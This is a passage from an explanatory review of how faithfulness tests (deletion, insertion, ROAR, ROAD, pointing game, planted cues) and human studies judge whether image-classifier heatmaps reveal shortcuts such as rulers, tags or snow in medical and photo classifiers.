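The check remains useful for finding methods that ignore the classifier's decision. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues scrambled only the last step of a brain-tumour classifier and compared the maps of 60 scans before and after. The rank correlation was 0.33 for Grad-CAM, 0.92 for LayerCAM and 1.00 for Eigen-CAM. LayerCAM weights every cell of a feature map by its own positive slope. Eigen-CAM had to score 1.00 because it summarises the feature maps without using the label. When they scrambled deeper layers as well, the differences between most methods were smaller than the variation between random draws.

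### Insertion and deletion curves

The insertion and deletion tests that Trędowicz and colleagues ran on SEAMS leave the network alone and change the photograph, revealing or hiding pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest. If the steps are equal in size and the class scores along the way are $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the area under the curve is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{s_0 + s_n}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} s_k\right)$$

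A good ranking should give a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. (This area has nothing to do with the AUC that measures a classifier's accuracy.)

The fox photograph has four regions, which for simplicity can count as equal in size. As before, the score is about 0.93 whenever the face is visible and 0 for pure fill. Three possible rankings give these results:

| Ranking, highest first | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
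|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, grass, body, sky | 0.93, 0.90, 0.40, 0.02, 0 | 0.45 | 0, 0.93, 0.93, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Face, sky, body, grass | 0.93, 0.90, 0.90, 0.45, 0 | 0.68 | 0, 0.93, 0.93, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Body, grass, face, sky | 0.93, 0.93, 0.93, 0.02, 0 | 0.59 | 0, 0.40, 0.90, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.67 |

LIME and RISE both produce the first ranking, which does best on both tests. The second ranking puts the useless sky ahead of the body and grass, but this doesn't hurt its insertion result, because the face alone already restores the model's score. On deletion, it does worse than even the third ranking, which has the worst insertion result. An auditor interested in the grass would therefore learn almost nothing from an insertion score.

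*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts one of the two numbers from the other, which gives 0.37, 0.14 and 0.09 for the three rankings. The difference doesn't show which test a map did badly on. The paper also presents maps optimised for these areas, so their high scores are partly a result of that optimisation. As an alternative measure, it reports the smallest change that makes the classifier switch labels.

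The shape of a map, as well as the fill, can affect these areas. On brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method had the highest insertion area (0.847, against 0.840 for HiResCAM), but its deletion area was much worse (0.510 against 0.442). They attribute the poor deletion result to the test. They argue that because their map is finely detailed, the test removes scattered pixels, which damages a scan less coherently than removing one solid patch, and that a scan with holes in it is especially unnatural. They may be right, but this explanation also lets them discount the test on which their method did poorly.

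### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the fall in a deletion curve comes from unnatural images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the labels was still there, as in the similar experiment by Carter and colleagues with Inception v3.

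Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the heatmap method, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains new networks on the altered images. The further the new networks' accuracy falls, the better the heatmap method. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and percentage.

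The first test used artificial data with 16 input numbers, only four of which helped to predict the label. The ranking was the worst possible, with the 12 useless numbers at the top. When the top-ranked numbers were removed without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When the model was retrained after each removal, accuracy stayed level until all the useless numbers were gone.

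On photographs, the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every percentage of pixels removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Two related methods did far better than random: one squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance instead of their average. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. They left the reason for future work.

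Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the shape of the removed area can greatly affect accuracy. They removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed random pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single random rectangle, although they didn't use the network to choose what to remove in either case. Removing scattered pixels loses less information because neighbouring pixels look much the same.

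Blurring a finished heatmap also improved its average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring cannot add information about the network, so Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score does not prove that a map contains more information. However, the improvement may have occurred because averaging out noise can make a ranking more accurate without adding information, so the random rectangles are clearer evidence that ROAR scores can mislead.

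A more basic problem for anyone looking for shortcuts is that ROAR tests a new network instead of the one under audit. Suppose a skin classifier relies entirely on the coloured calibration patches, and its heatmap correctly highlights them. ROAR removes the patches from all the images and trains a new network, which learns to use the lesions instead. Accuracy may hardly fall, in which case the faithful heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can delay the fall, so they suggest removing several different percentages of the pixels. But that helps only if the heatmap also ranks the lesions highly, and a faithful heatmap of this classifier would not.

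A two-pixel example from Song and colleagues shows that the opposite error can occur. The label always equals the first pixel, and the second pixel is random. A map that always ranks the first pixel higher gets the best possible ROAR score, because removing that pixel leaves nothing to predict the label from. Yet the map is the same for every network, so it contains no information about any of them.

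The holes can also reveal the label, as the grey silhouette of the fox does, and retraining lets the new network learn their shapes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) presents a remedy called ROAD (remove and debias), which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. A separate network trained to detect the replaced pixels was much less accurate with this fill than with a fixed colour. On CIFAR-10, the results with and without retraining then agreed well enough to drop the retraining step. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), the fill works only for images, which is not a limitation when testing image classifiers.

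| Test | Network tested | Problem it repairs | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the one under audit | | unnatural images lower the score by themselves |
| ROAR | a new one | the new network is used to the holes | the new network may use other evidence; holes can reveal the label |
| ROAD | the one under audit | holes are harder to see and the images look more natural | compact maps still have an advantage |

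ROAD skips ROAR's retraining, so it is more suitable for an audit and takes much less computation. It still gives compact maps better scores, and blurring improved the ROAD result in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons. The fill probably contributes to this because it nearly restores scattered pixels, as in the SEAMS tests, but cannot restore the middle of a large hole.

### Pointing at the object

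Localisation tests compare the heatmap with an outline or box that a person has drawn around the object, without running the classifier again. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel is inside the outline. Overlap tests keep every pixel above a threshold, often half the maximum, and divide the area shared with the outline by the total area the two cover.

Localisation tests are valid only if the classifier relies on the object, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Suppose a fox classifier relies entirely on grass. A faithful heatmap is brightest on the grass, so its brightest point misses the fox in every photograph and it scores 0%. An edge detector that responds most strongly to fur might score nearly 100%. An auditor who chose a heatmap method by its pointing score would then choose the edge detector and miss the classifier's reliance on grass.

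LayerCAM found brain tumours fairly often in one test, but mostly without using the classifier's decision. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the pointing game on 859 brain scans with outlined tumours. Their own method scored highest, at 43.3%, and LayerCAM was the best of the existing methods, with 30.7% against 19.9% for Grad-CAM. But LayerCAM was also one of the two methods whose maps barely changed after the team scrambled the classifier's last step.

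Some maps of the same scans may also be faithful but score poorly. Gliomas and meningiomas, two types of brain tumour, covered similar areas, but compared with a uniform map, the new method's maps put 4.2 times as much of their brightness inside the outlines of meningiomas and only 1.7 times as much inside those of gliomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier also uses the swelling around gliomas, which lies outside the outline. If so, the glioma maps score lower because they correctly highlight that swelling. Covering the swelling and running the classifier again would help test this.

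Object size also affects the scores. In PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the boxes cover 44% of the image on average, so a random point would be a hit 44% of the time. Large boxes also favour diffuse maps in the overlap test. In that test, Grad-CAM++ had an overlap of 0.43 and Grad-CAM 0.38, although Grad-CAM put more of its brightness inside the boxes.

### Models with a known answer

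Researchers can score a heatmap against a correct answer if they build the task so that only one part of the image can reveal the label. Yona and Greenfeld took images of handwritten digits and added a rectangle, a circle or nothing, at random. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape, and each reached 99% accuracy. The digit doesn't predict the shape, so an accurate shape network has to use the shape. In the examples they show, both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the digit network and the shape for the shape network.

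Using the same image with two networks is a good safeguard, because an edge detector would give the same map both times and be wrong at least once. The correct map is less certain for the pairs of photographs. That network was only 77% accurate, so some of its decisions may have depended on something other than the photograph that determined the label.

Computer-generated scenes allow more complicated tasks. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek, pairs rendered pictures of simple objects with questions about them and masks of the objects that matter for each answer. These masks come from the scene and the question rather than the network, so a faithful heatmap could disagree with them if the network has found a shortcut to the answer.

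Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, warns that results on data with known answers may not hold for real data. A method that finds a white rectangle next to a digit may well miss a faint ruler beside a mole. Auditors can reduce this problem by planting a known cue in their own images. For a skin classifier, they could add rulers to the malignant training images, train a network of the same design on them, and confirm that adding or removing a ruler changes its output. If this network's heatmaps don't show the ruler, then the absence of rulers from the real product's heatmaps is weak evidence that the product ignores them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used planted cues of this kind in their 2022 study of unknown shortcuts.

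If a method reveals that a network specially trained for the test relies on a ruler in the image, this shows only that the method can detect such a cue. The classifier being audited has different weights and may combine the ruler with other evidence in a way the test network does not.

### Two studies of disagreement from 2026

Poolpol and colleagues, whose breast MRI study appeared in September 2026, compared seven heatmap methods on one transformer. The collection contained 1,022 scans of single breasts with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and they kept 116 for testing. They removed or restored patches in steps of 5% by blocking the transformer's attention to them, so these results do not depend on a fill colour. The main results were:

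| Heatmap | Deletion area (lower is better) | Deletion, first 30% only | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.173 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.117 | 0.637 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.110 | 0.621 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.133 | 0.583 |
| Grad-SAM (attention weighted by gradients) | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.525 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how one tests them, but their figures show more agreement about the top two. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout take the first two places in every column, as they did in the deletion tests with three fill colours, and only their order changes. HiResCAM and Grad-SAM swap places between deletion and insertion, but their deletion scores differ by only 0.005. The lower places are also uncertain because the paper gives two deletion areas for another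 method, GMAR, 0.412 and 0.445, under what appear to be the same conditions.

Making maps specific to one label made a larger difference. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps for all three labels, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. The area for gradient-weighted rollout rose to 0.409, about the same as for plain rollout, which never uses the label. The advantage of gradient-weighted rollout in this test therefore seems to come from being specific to one label.

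Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout both scored well, and almost equally, but their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because there were only 116 test scans and the classifier was right 57% of the time.

In the second study, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (November 2026) rewrite eight existing criteria in a common mathematical form and sort them into three groups. Some criteria test whether the values in a map predict how much the score changes. Others test whether removing the highlighted features lowers the score, as deletion does. The rest test whether the highlighted features are enough to support a high score, as insertion does, or whether changing everything else leaves the score unchanged. The study contains no image experiments.

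To prove that the groups can disagree, they construct a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations, each of which gives the four features different values:

| Two highest-ranked features | Error in predicting the single drops | Score lost when only these two stay | Score lost when these two go |
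|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The best explanation in each column is in bold, and it differs from column to column. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet its top two features alone produce a score of only 1. The model is fairly ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. But Shanklin and colleagues chose the model's scores to produce these reversals, so the example does not show how often they occur with real image classifiers.

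Highlighting a region can mean that it is necessary or that it is sufficient, so more test images or a better fill would not remove this kind of disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that people should choose a criterion based on what they need the explanation for. They apply this to the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants, where even the legal rules leave some choices open.

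### Matching the test to the audit question

For an image classifier, the choice might look like this:

| Audit question | Suitable test | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the map depend on this classifier at all? | scramble the weights, starting with the last layer | noise passes too |
| Does the decision depend on the highlighted region? | deletion or ROAD, with at least two fills | other regions may keep the label |
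| Is the highlighted region enough for the decision? | insertion | says little about lower-ranked regions |
| Would this method reveal a ruler if the classifier used one? | a network trained to rely on a planted ruler | the real classifier may use the ruler differently |
| Which pixels help to predict the label in this dataset? | ROAR | says little about what the classifier under audit uses |
| Does the classifier's evidence lie on the object? | localisation, for a map that has passed other tests | a low score may mean a shortcut or a poor map |

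A sufficient pixel set needs separate treatment because the search that found it has already tested whether it is sufficient. Repeating that test with the same fill will always succeed, so a perfect result shows only that the program works.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) describes its masks as faithful "by nature" to the classifier's prediction on the masked image, so it tests them with insertion and deletion curves for the prediction on the unmasked image. Overall, the masks did better than maps made by covering one part of the image at a time, although those maps produced steeper curves at first. The test filled the hidden pixels with the same kind of noise that the method uses, so a different fill would have been a more independent check.

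Randomizing the weights is not a sufficient test for these sets either. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its learned masks changed as more layers were randomized, and counts this as a pass. But a search that returned an arbitrary set each time would also pass, so the auditor also has to check that repeated searches on the trained network give similar sets. Trędowicz and colleagues ran both checks on SEAMS.

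The most useful additional test is to hide the set in the original photograph, which would show that the fox's face is sufficient but not necessary. Placing the same face over photographs of streets and kitchens would show whether the classifier still outputs "fox" in surroundings that the search never used.

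## Whether people find a hidden cue with these pictures

A faithful picture reveals a shortcut only if the viewer notices the cue and realises that it should not matter. This was easy for the students who saw the husky explanations, because snow is conspicuous and clearly not part of a wolf. An engineer who receives a finished X-ray classifier doesn't know whether there is a cue to find, or whether it would be a tag or a scanner mark. Researchers can recreate this situation by planting a cue, training a model to rely on it, and showing the explanations to people who don't know what the cue is.

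### A tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around this problem. They trained classifiers to estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. They added a cue to the training images of one class: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on every image of a child in the "pre-puberty" group and on no others.

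Planting a cue does not guarantee that the model uses it, so they measured its effect with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the linked class $j$, added the cue, and counted how often the label changed to $j$:

$$\text{score} = P\big(\text{label}(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; \text{label}(x \text{ without cue}) \neq j\big)$$

If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays changes 180 of the labels to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The study therefore leaves out models that rely on a cue only some of the time. Real shortcuts can score between those thresholds. With one of the scale bars that Winkler and colleagues tested, the commercial skin classifier cleared only half as many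 harmless moles, which corresponds to a score of roughly 0.5.

### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

Because the experimenters know the cue, they can draw the ideal heatmap for a spurious model, which marks the cue and nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with this ideal and with each other, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. For the dog breeds with the planted tag, the values were:

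| Measure | What it compares | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | spurious model's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Unknown cue | both models' maps of an untagged image | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | both models' maps of a tagged image | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
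| False alarm, against the ideal | normal model's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

A high value is good in the first row and bad in the others. All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the spurious model was given an image with one. But the normal model does not use the tag, and its maps resembled the tag-only picture almost as closely as the spurious model's did, or more closely with the input gradient (0.76 against 0.71). An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a bright tag in a map that the model uses it.

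The scores separated the two models more clearly on the hand X-rays, with 0.65 to 0.81 for the spurious model and 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal one. The index may also exaggerate the false alarms, because it counts two blank areas as a perfect match. Any map that is dark over most of the photograph therefore scores fairly high against an ideal map that is blank except for the tag.

The known-cue values for the dog breeds fell to between 0.29 and 0.35 with the blurred background, so the maps barely indicated the cue even when it was present. The figures for the hand X-rays are less clear, because one table in the paper gives 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur and another gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

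### How much the unknown-cue values prove

The unknown-cue measure represents an auditor who has only images without the tag. If the spurious and normal models have similar maps for these images, the maps cannot alert the auditor. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmap methods do not reveal an unknown tag. Yet three of the four methods had similarities of about 0.4 for the dogs and 0.32 to 0.39 for the two kinds of X-ray, which the researchers class as weak on their own scale. Taken literally, these values mean the two models' maps looked quite different. Only Guided Backpropagation, with similarities of 0.64 to 0.75, fits the argument well, and its maps change little whatever the network has learned.

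Weak similarity doesn't show that the auditor would be warned, either. Two normal models trained from different random starting weights might also have maps with a similarity of 0.4, in which case the tag would not explain the difference. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition, so they could have measured this, but their tables do not include it.

Their conclusion is probably right for a simpler reason, which is that a heatmap cannot mark a tag that isn't in the image. If the map of an untagged dog mostly covers the dog, an auditor with only one model has nothing to compare it with and no reason to suspect a problem.

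### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues, but not the other group.

Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw SmoothGrad maps or one of two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as pictures with tags. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affected the model's error on the image in question. The median ratings were as follows, with an asterisk for conditions that the paper marks as statistically significant:

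| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, while those without explanations gave it 4. The people who saw the maps were less confident in the model but did not clearly reject it. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure, which is reasonable if the purpose is to keep a defective model out of a hospital.

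The maps may have helped somewhat, though. SmoothGrad users gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the spurious one a 3, whereas people who saw influential training images gave both models a 3 and may simply have become more cautious. But a one-point difference between medians is small, and among the warned participants who saw no explanations, the spurious model got the higher median, 4 against 3.

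Only the group with both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the spurious model. This makes sense because TCAV directly tests a named concept, but someone has to think of that concept first. A warning did not help SmoothGrad users in the same way. Their median for the spurious model was still 3, and this time the paper does not mark it as significant.

### When heatmaps helped

Heatmaps can help people considerably when the cue is easy to see. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether 1,150 people recruited online could predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without any explanation. Some groups also saw heatmaps while studying. Each person took part in only one condition, unlike the students in the original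 husky experiment.

In the husky and wolf task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly in the last round, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. SmoothGrad and a method that hides one patch at a time also helped significantly. A control group saw maps that were made without the classifier and marked whatever stands out in a photograph. This group predicted 61.4% correctly. Since these maps didn't help, the benefit of the others came from the information they contained about the classifier.

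The second task was to predict how a network sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts cannot tell apart by shape. Several kinds of heatmap helped too, but the gain was smaller, from 78.6% to 86.3% with SmoothGrad in the last round. In the third task, a network had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, and none of the six heatmap methods helped.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. When a map highlights the ground, viewers can easily tell that the cue is snow. When it highlights a fox's ears, which both kinds of fox have, they still have to work out whether the size, shape or colour matters. In line with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, though this is only a correlation over three tasks that also differed in other ways. Deletion scores, a test of faithfulness,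 did not predict which methods would help people. Fel, one of the same researchers, concludes in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024) that heatmaps are good enough for spotting biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones.

The husky result is compatible with the dog-breed study because the husky participants had an easier task. They only had to notice that snow went with "wolf", without deciding whether the model was fit for use. Half of the answers they studied were wrong, a strong hint that the classifier was not relying on the animal, whereas an auditor with an ordinary test set may see hardly any errors. The husky participants could also see the cue throughout and could already tell a dog from its background.

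A visible cue is still not always enough. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Reasoning with trees*, trained three networks to tell cats from dogs on skewed collections. In the first, every cat was on a cushion; in the second, every dog was near a grid, such as a fence; in the third, every cat was with a person. They showed 34 volunteers five explanations for each network and method and asked what the highlighted regions referred to:

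| Planted cue | Grad-CAM read as the animal | Grad-CAM read as the cue or background | LIME read as the cue or background | The paper's best-performing method overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cushions | 97.1% | 0% | 14.7% | 46.9% |
| Grids | 100% | 0% | 5.9% | 59.4% |
| People | 70.6% | 14.7% | 50.0% | 57.6% |

Their own method, in the last column, divides the image along visible edges and measures the effect of hiding each region. Even with this method, only 18.8% of the volunteers identified the cushions as the cue.

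Grad-CAM was the most helpful method for the huskies and the least helpful here. This may be because its coarse maps cannot separate a cat from the cushion under it, and people who see both highlighted will say "cat". Some of these answers may also have been correct. Training on skewed images makes a shortcut likely, but a network may still use the animal as well. A spurious score for each network would help show how many of the "animal" answers were mistakes.

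### Judging whether a label is right

In other experiments, people decided whether a classifier had labelled an image correctly. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 people photographs with the label and confidence score from ResNet-34. Some participants also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images with the same label. A third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary errors, and a third were errors the researchers had caused by slightly altering the pixels.

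| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap made from fixed-area masks | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Outline of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the heatmaps made almost no difference, and a map made without using the classifier worked about as well as Grad-CAM. Showing people similar training images helped more. On the dog breeds, none of the explanations improved on the confidence score alone. Since two-thirds of the labels were wrong, a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on the dog breeds.

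These figures depend heavily on the deliberately altered images. When Nguyen and colleagues left those out and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, people shown similar training images judged 82.9% of the dog labels correctly, slightly more than the 81.1% from a simple threshold on the classifier's confidence. Among 11 machine learning experts, the six who saw training images were right 76.7% of the time and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, but these groups are too small for firm conclusions.

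A feature repeated across similar training images would be easier for an auditor to notice than a bright patch on one photograph, though this experiment did not test that. If a skin classifier relies on rulers, for example, the training images it ranks as most similar to a lesion with a ruler may all contain rulers too. The influence functions in the 2022 study produced some of this repetition. When the test image contained the planted cue, more of the top-ranked training images for the spurious model contained it as well. Yet the people who used these explanations still gave that model a rating of 3, so noticing a common feature may not be enough to make someone distrust a model.

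In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) showed 139 participants a photograph, its true label and one explanation, but not the predicted label, and asked whether the classifier had been right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were right 69.8% of the time with the classifier's confidence scores, 60.3% with Grad-CAM, and about 54% with either LIME or Integrated Gradients.

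Grad-CAM's results were also uneven. People recognised 78.4% of the correct predictions, which implies that they caught only about 42% of the wrong ones. With SHAP, which scores regions by their average effect over many combinations, they recognised 33.5% of the correct predictions and caught 78.1% of the wrong ones. Grad-CAM seems to have made people more trusting in general, and SHAP more suspicious, but both helped only a little in telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

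### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have tested new ways of presenting explanations, but mostly without hiding a cue for people to find. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) had 24 people explore explanations of a bird classifier. They liked a picture better when moving the pointer over it brought up labels than when it was fixed, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly. The explanations were mock-ups, so the study cannot show whether anyone would discover a real model's shortcut.

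One version let participants change parts of the bird, such as the colour of a wing, and see how the explanation and label changed. Half of them found this overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, people made one change at a time and undid it before trying another. That is a sensible way to test a suspected cue, so an audit tool might work better if it offered one edit at a time.

In their September 2026 study of MorphoSHAP, Prabhakaran and colleagues showed 43 people masked images with only the highest-rated region visible and asked them to choose the object from four options. People recognised 89.7% of the objects with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. The same people then saw the heatmaps side by side with the correct label and voted for the clearest explanation. MorphoSHAP received 60.1% of the votes and Grad-CAM 15.2%.

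Neither result is a test for shortcuts. If the classifier relied on grass to identify a fox, a faithful mask would do badly, as it would in the pointing game, because people could not recognise the fox from the grass. Similarly, volunteers could rarely name a CIFAR-10 object from 5% of its pixels, which was a sign that the networks could use information that people could not.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses a task closer to an auditor's problem. Its 200 participants saw a heatmap on a photograph with at least two objects and had to work out which one the map was meant to explain. This tests whether a map visibly depends on the label, a test that plain attention rollout would fail. But the right answer is always an object, so a map that correctly marked a spurious cue would count as a mistake.

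In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students looked at gradient maps from three differently trained models and rated statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Such ratings measure how convincing a map is, but they cannot show whether the trust is justified unless some of the models deserve distrust.

### Preferring the expected picture

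People also tend to favour explanations that look right to them, which is a disadvantage when the purpose is to find something wrong. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024), 24 trained annotators rated explanations from 20 methods. The questions included whether an explanation matched how they would explain the label and whether they could trust it. Methods that reduce a network's feature maps to their main patterns, such as Eigen-CAM, tended to get better ratings. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that these methods remove confusing detail.

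Eigen-CAM does not use the label, so people can evidently prefer a picture that contains no information about why the model chose one label over another. The benchmark also includes a program that learns to predict the human ratings, so developers can score new methods without recruiting people. If a developer optimised for the first question, heatmaps that cover the lesion would score well even when the model relies on the ruler.

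The strongest evidence that a misleading explanation can create trust comes from outside image classification. As Labarta and colleagues recount, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a program that made bail decisions using prohibited features such as race or gender. They gave it explanations that instead named acceptable features, such as earlier time in prison. In a study with 41 participants, people were 9.8 times more likely to trust the program with these explanations than without any, although its decisions were the same. A heatmap that covers the lesion and leaves out the ruler could similarly reassure a doctor, though this experiment did not test pictures.

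### Which images and which class to inspect

Adebayo and colleagues recommend making heatmaps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class linked to that cue. Both conditions are easy to overlook. In the ISIC skin collection, the coloured patches appear only in benign images, so an auditor who inspected only malignant ones, because missing a melanoma is the more dangerous error, would never see a patch. Choosing the wrong class can also hide the cue, because a Grad-CAM map for "malignant" may not highlight a patch that a map for "benign" would.

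A small random sample can easily miss a rare cue. If 2% of the images contain a ruler, a sample of 20 has a 67% chance of containing none. The auditor should look through the images first and choose some that contain each mark that might matter, such as a tag, ruler or border. People who know how the images were made can suggest what to look for. A dermatologist such as Novoa would think of rulers much sooner than an engineer. Images for sufficient pixel sets should be chosen the same way, because a search on a photograph without a ruler cannot return a set that includes one.

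The heatmap should then go to someone who knows which cue is suspected, along with a heatmap of the same image with the cue removed. Heatmaps from normal models can also highlight a tag, so a highlighted tag is a reason to measure how much the class score changes when the tag is removed.

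## Why a reassuring picture can mislead

Suppose a heatmap of the fox photograph is bright on the face and dark on the grass, and a search confirms that the face alone is enough to keep the label. Even if both pictures are accurate, the auditor cannot rule out that the classifier depends on the background. A dark region may still influence the output, a shortcut may not correspond to a particular region, and the classifier may treat other photographs differently.

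### A sufficient face does not clear the grass

The fox classifier is a counterexample, because it still gives the label "fox" when the face is hidden and only the body and grass are visible. Even a much stronger kind of sufficiency would not rule this out. Kelly and Chockler compare their pixel sets with abductive explanations, a concept from formal logic. A set of pixels is an abductive explanation if the classifier gives the same label whatever values all the other pixels take. A face that passed this test would be labelled "fox" on snow, in a kitchen or surrounded by random noise. Programs can compute such explanations efficiently only for linear or monotonic classifiers, and real image classifiers are neither. Even if a program could compute one, the guarantee would cover only pictures that contain exactly that face, so the grass could still produce the label "fox" in a photograph of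 an empty meadow.

### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

A heatmap marks a place in the image, and several different features can occupy the same place. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) gives an example with two facial attribute classifiers, "big nose" and "pointy nose", which share a network and differ only in the weights of the last layer. The input gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all highlight the same area around the nose for both classifiers.

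Yet the two classifiers respond to nearly opposite features. Cohen and colleagues used an image generator to alter photographs until the "pointy nose" score fell, aiming for a drop of 0.6, and then ran the "big nose" classifier on the altered pictures. On average, the "big nose" score rose by 86% of the amount the "pointy nose" score fell. If the heatmaps show absolute values, that would explain their overlap, because the same pixels can raise one score and lower the other. Keeping the signs might separate the maps, but it would not show whether the width, outline or shading of the nose matters.

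According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps of birds usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so a reader can only guess whether the label depended on a colour, a texture or the shape of a part. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019) acknowledges the same limit for brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease.

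A heatmap centred on the right object does not rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut may be on the object itself. If a clinic photographed worrying moles with a flash and harmless ones without, a classifier could learn to detect the glare on the mole. Its heatmaps would be bright on the mole, where a dermatologist would hope to see them.

### Cues that have no location

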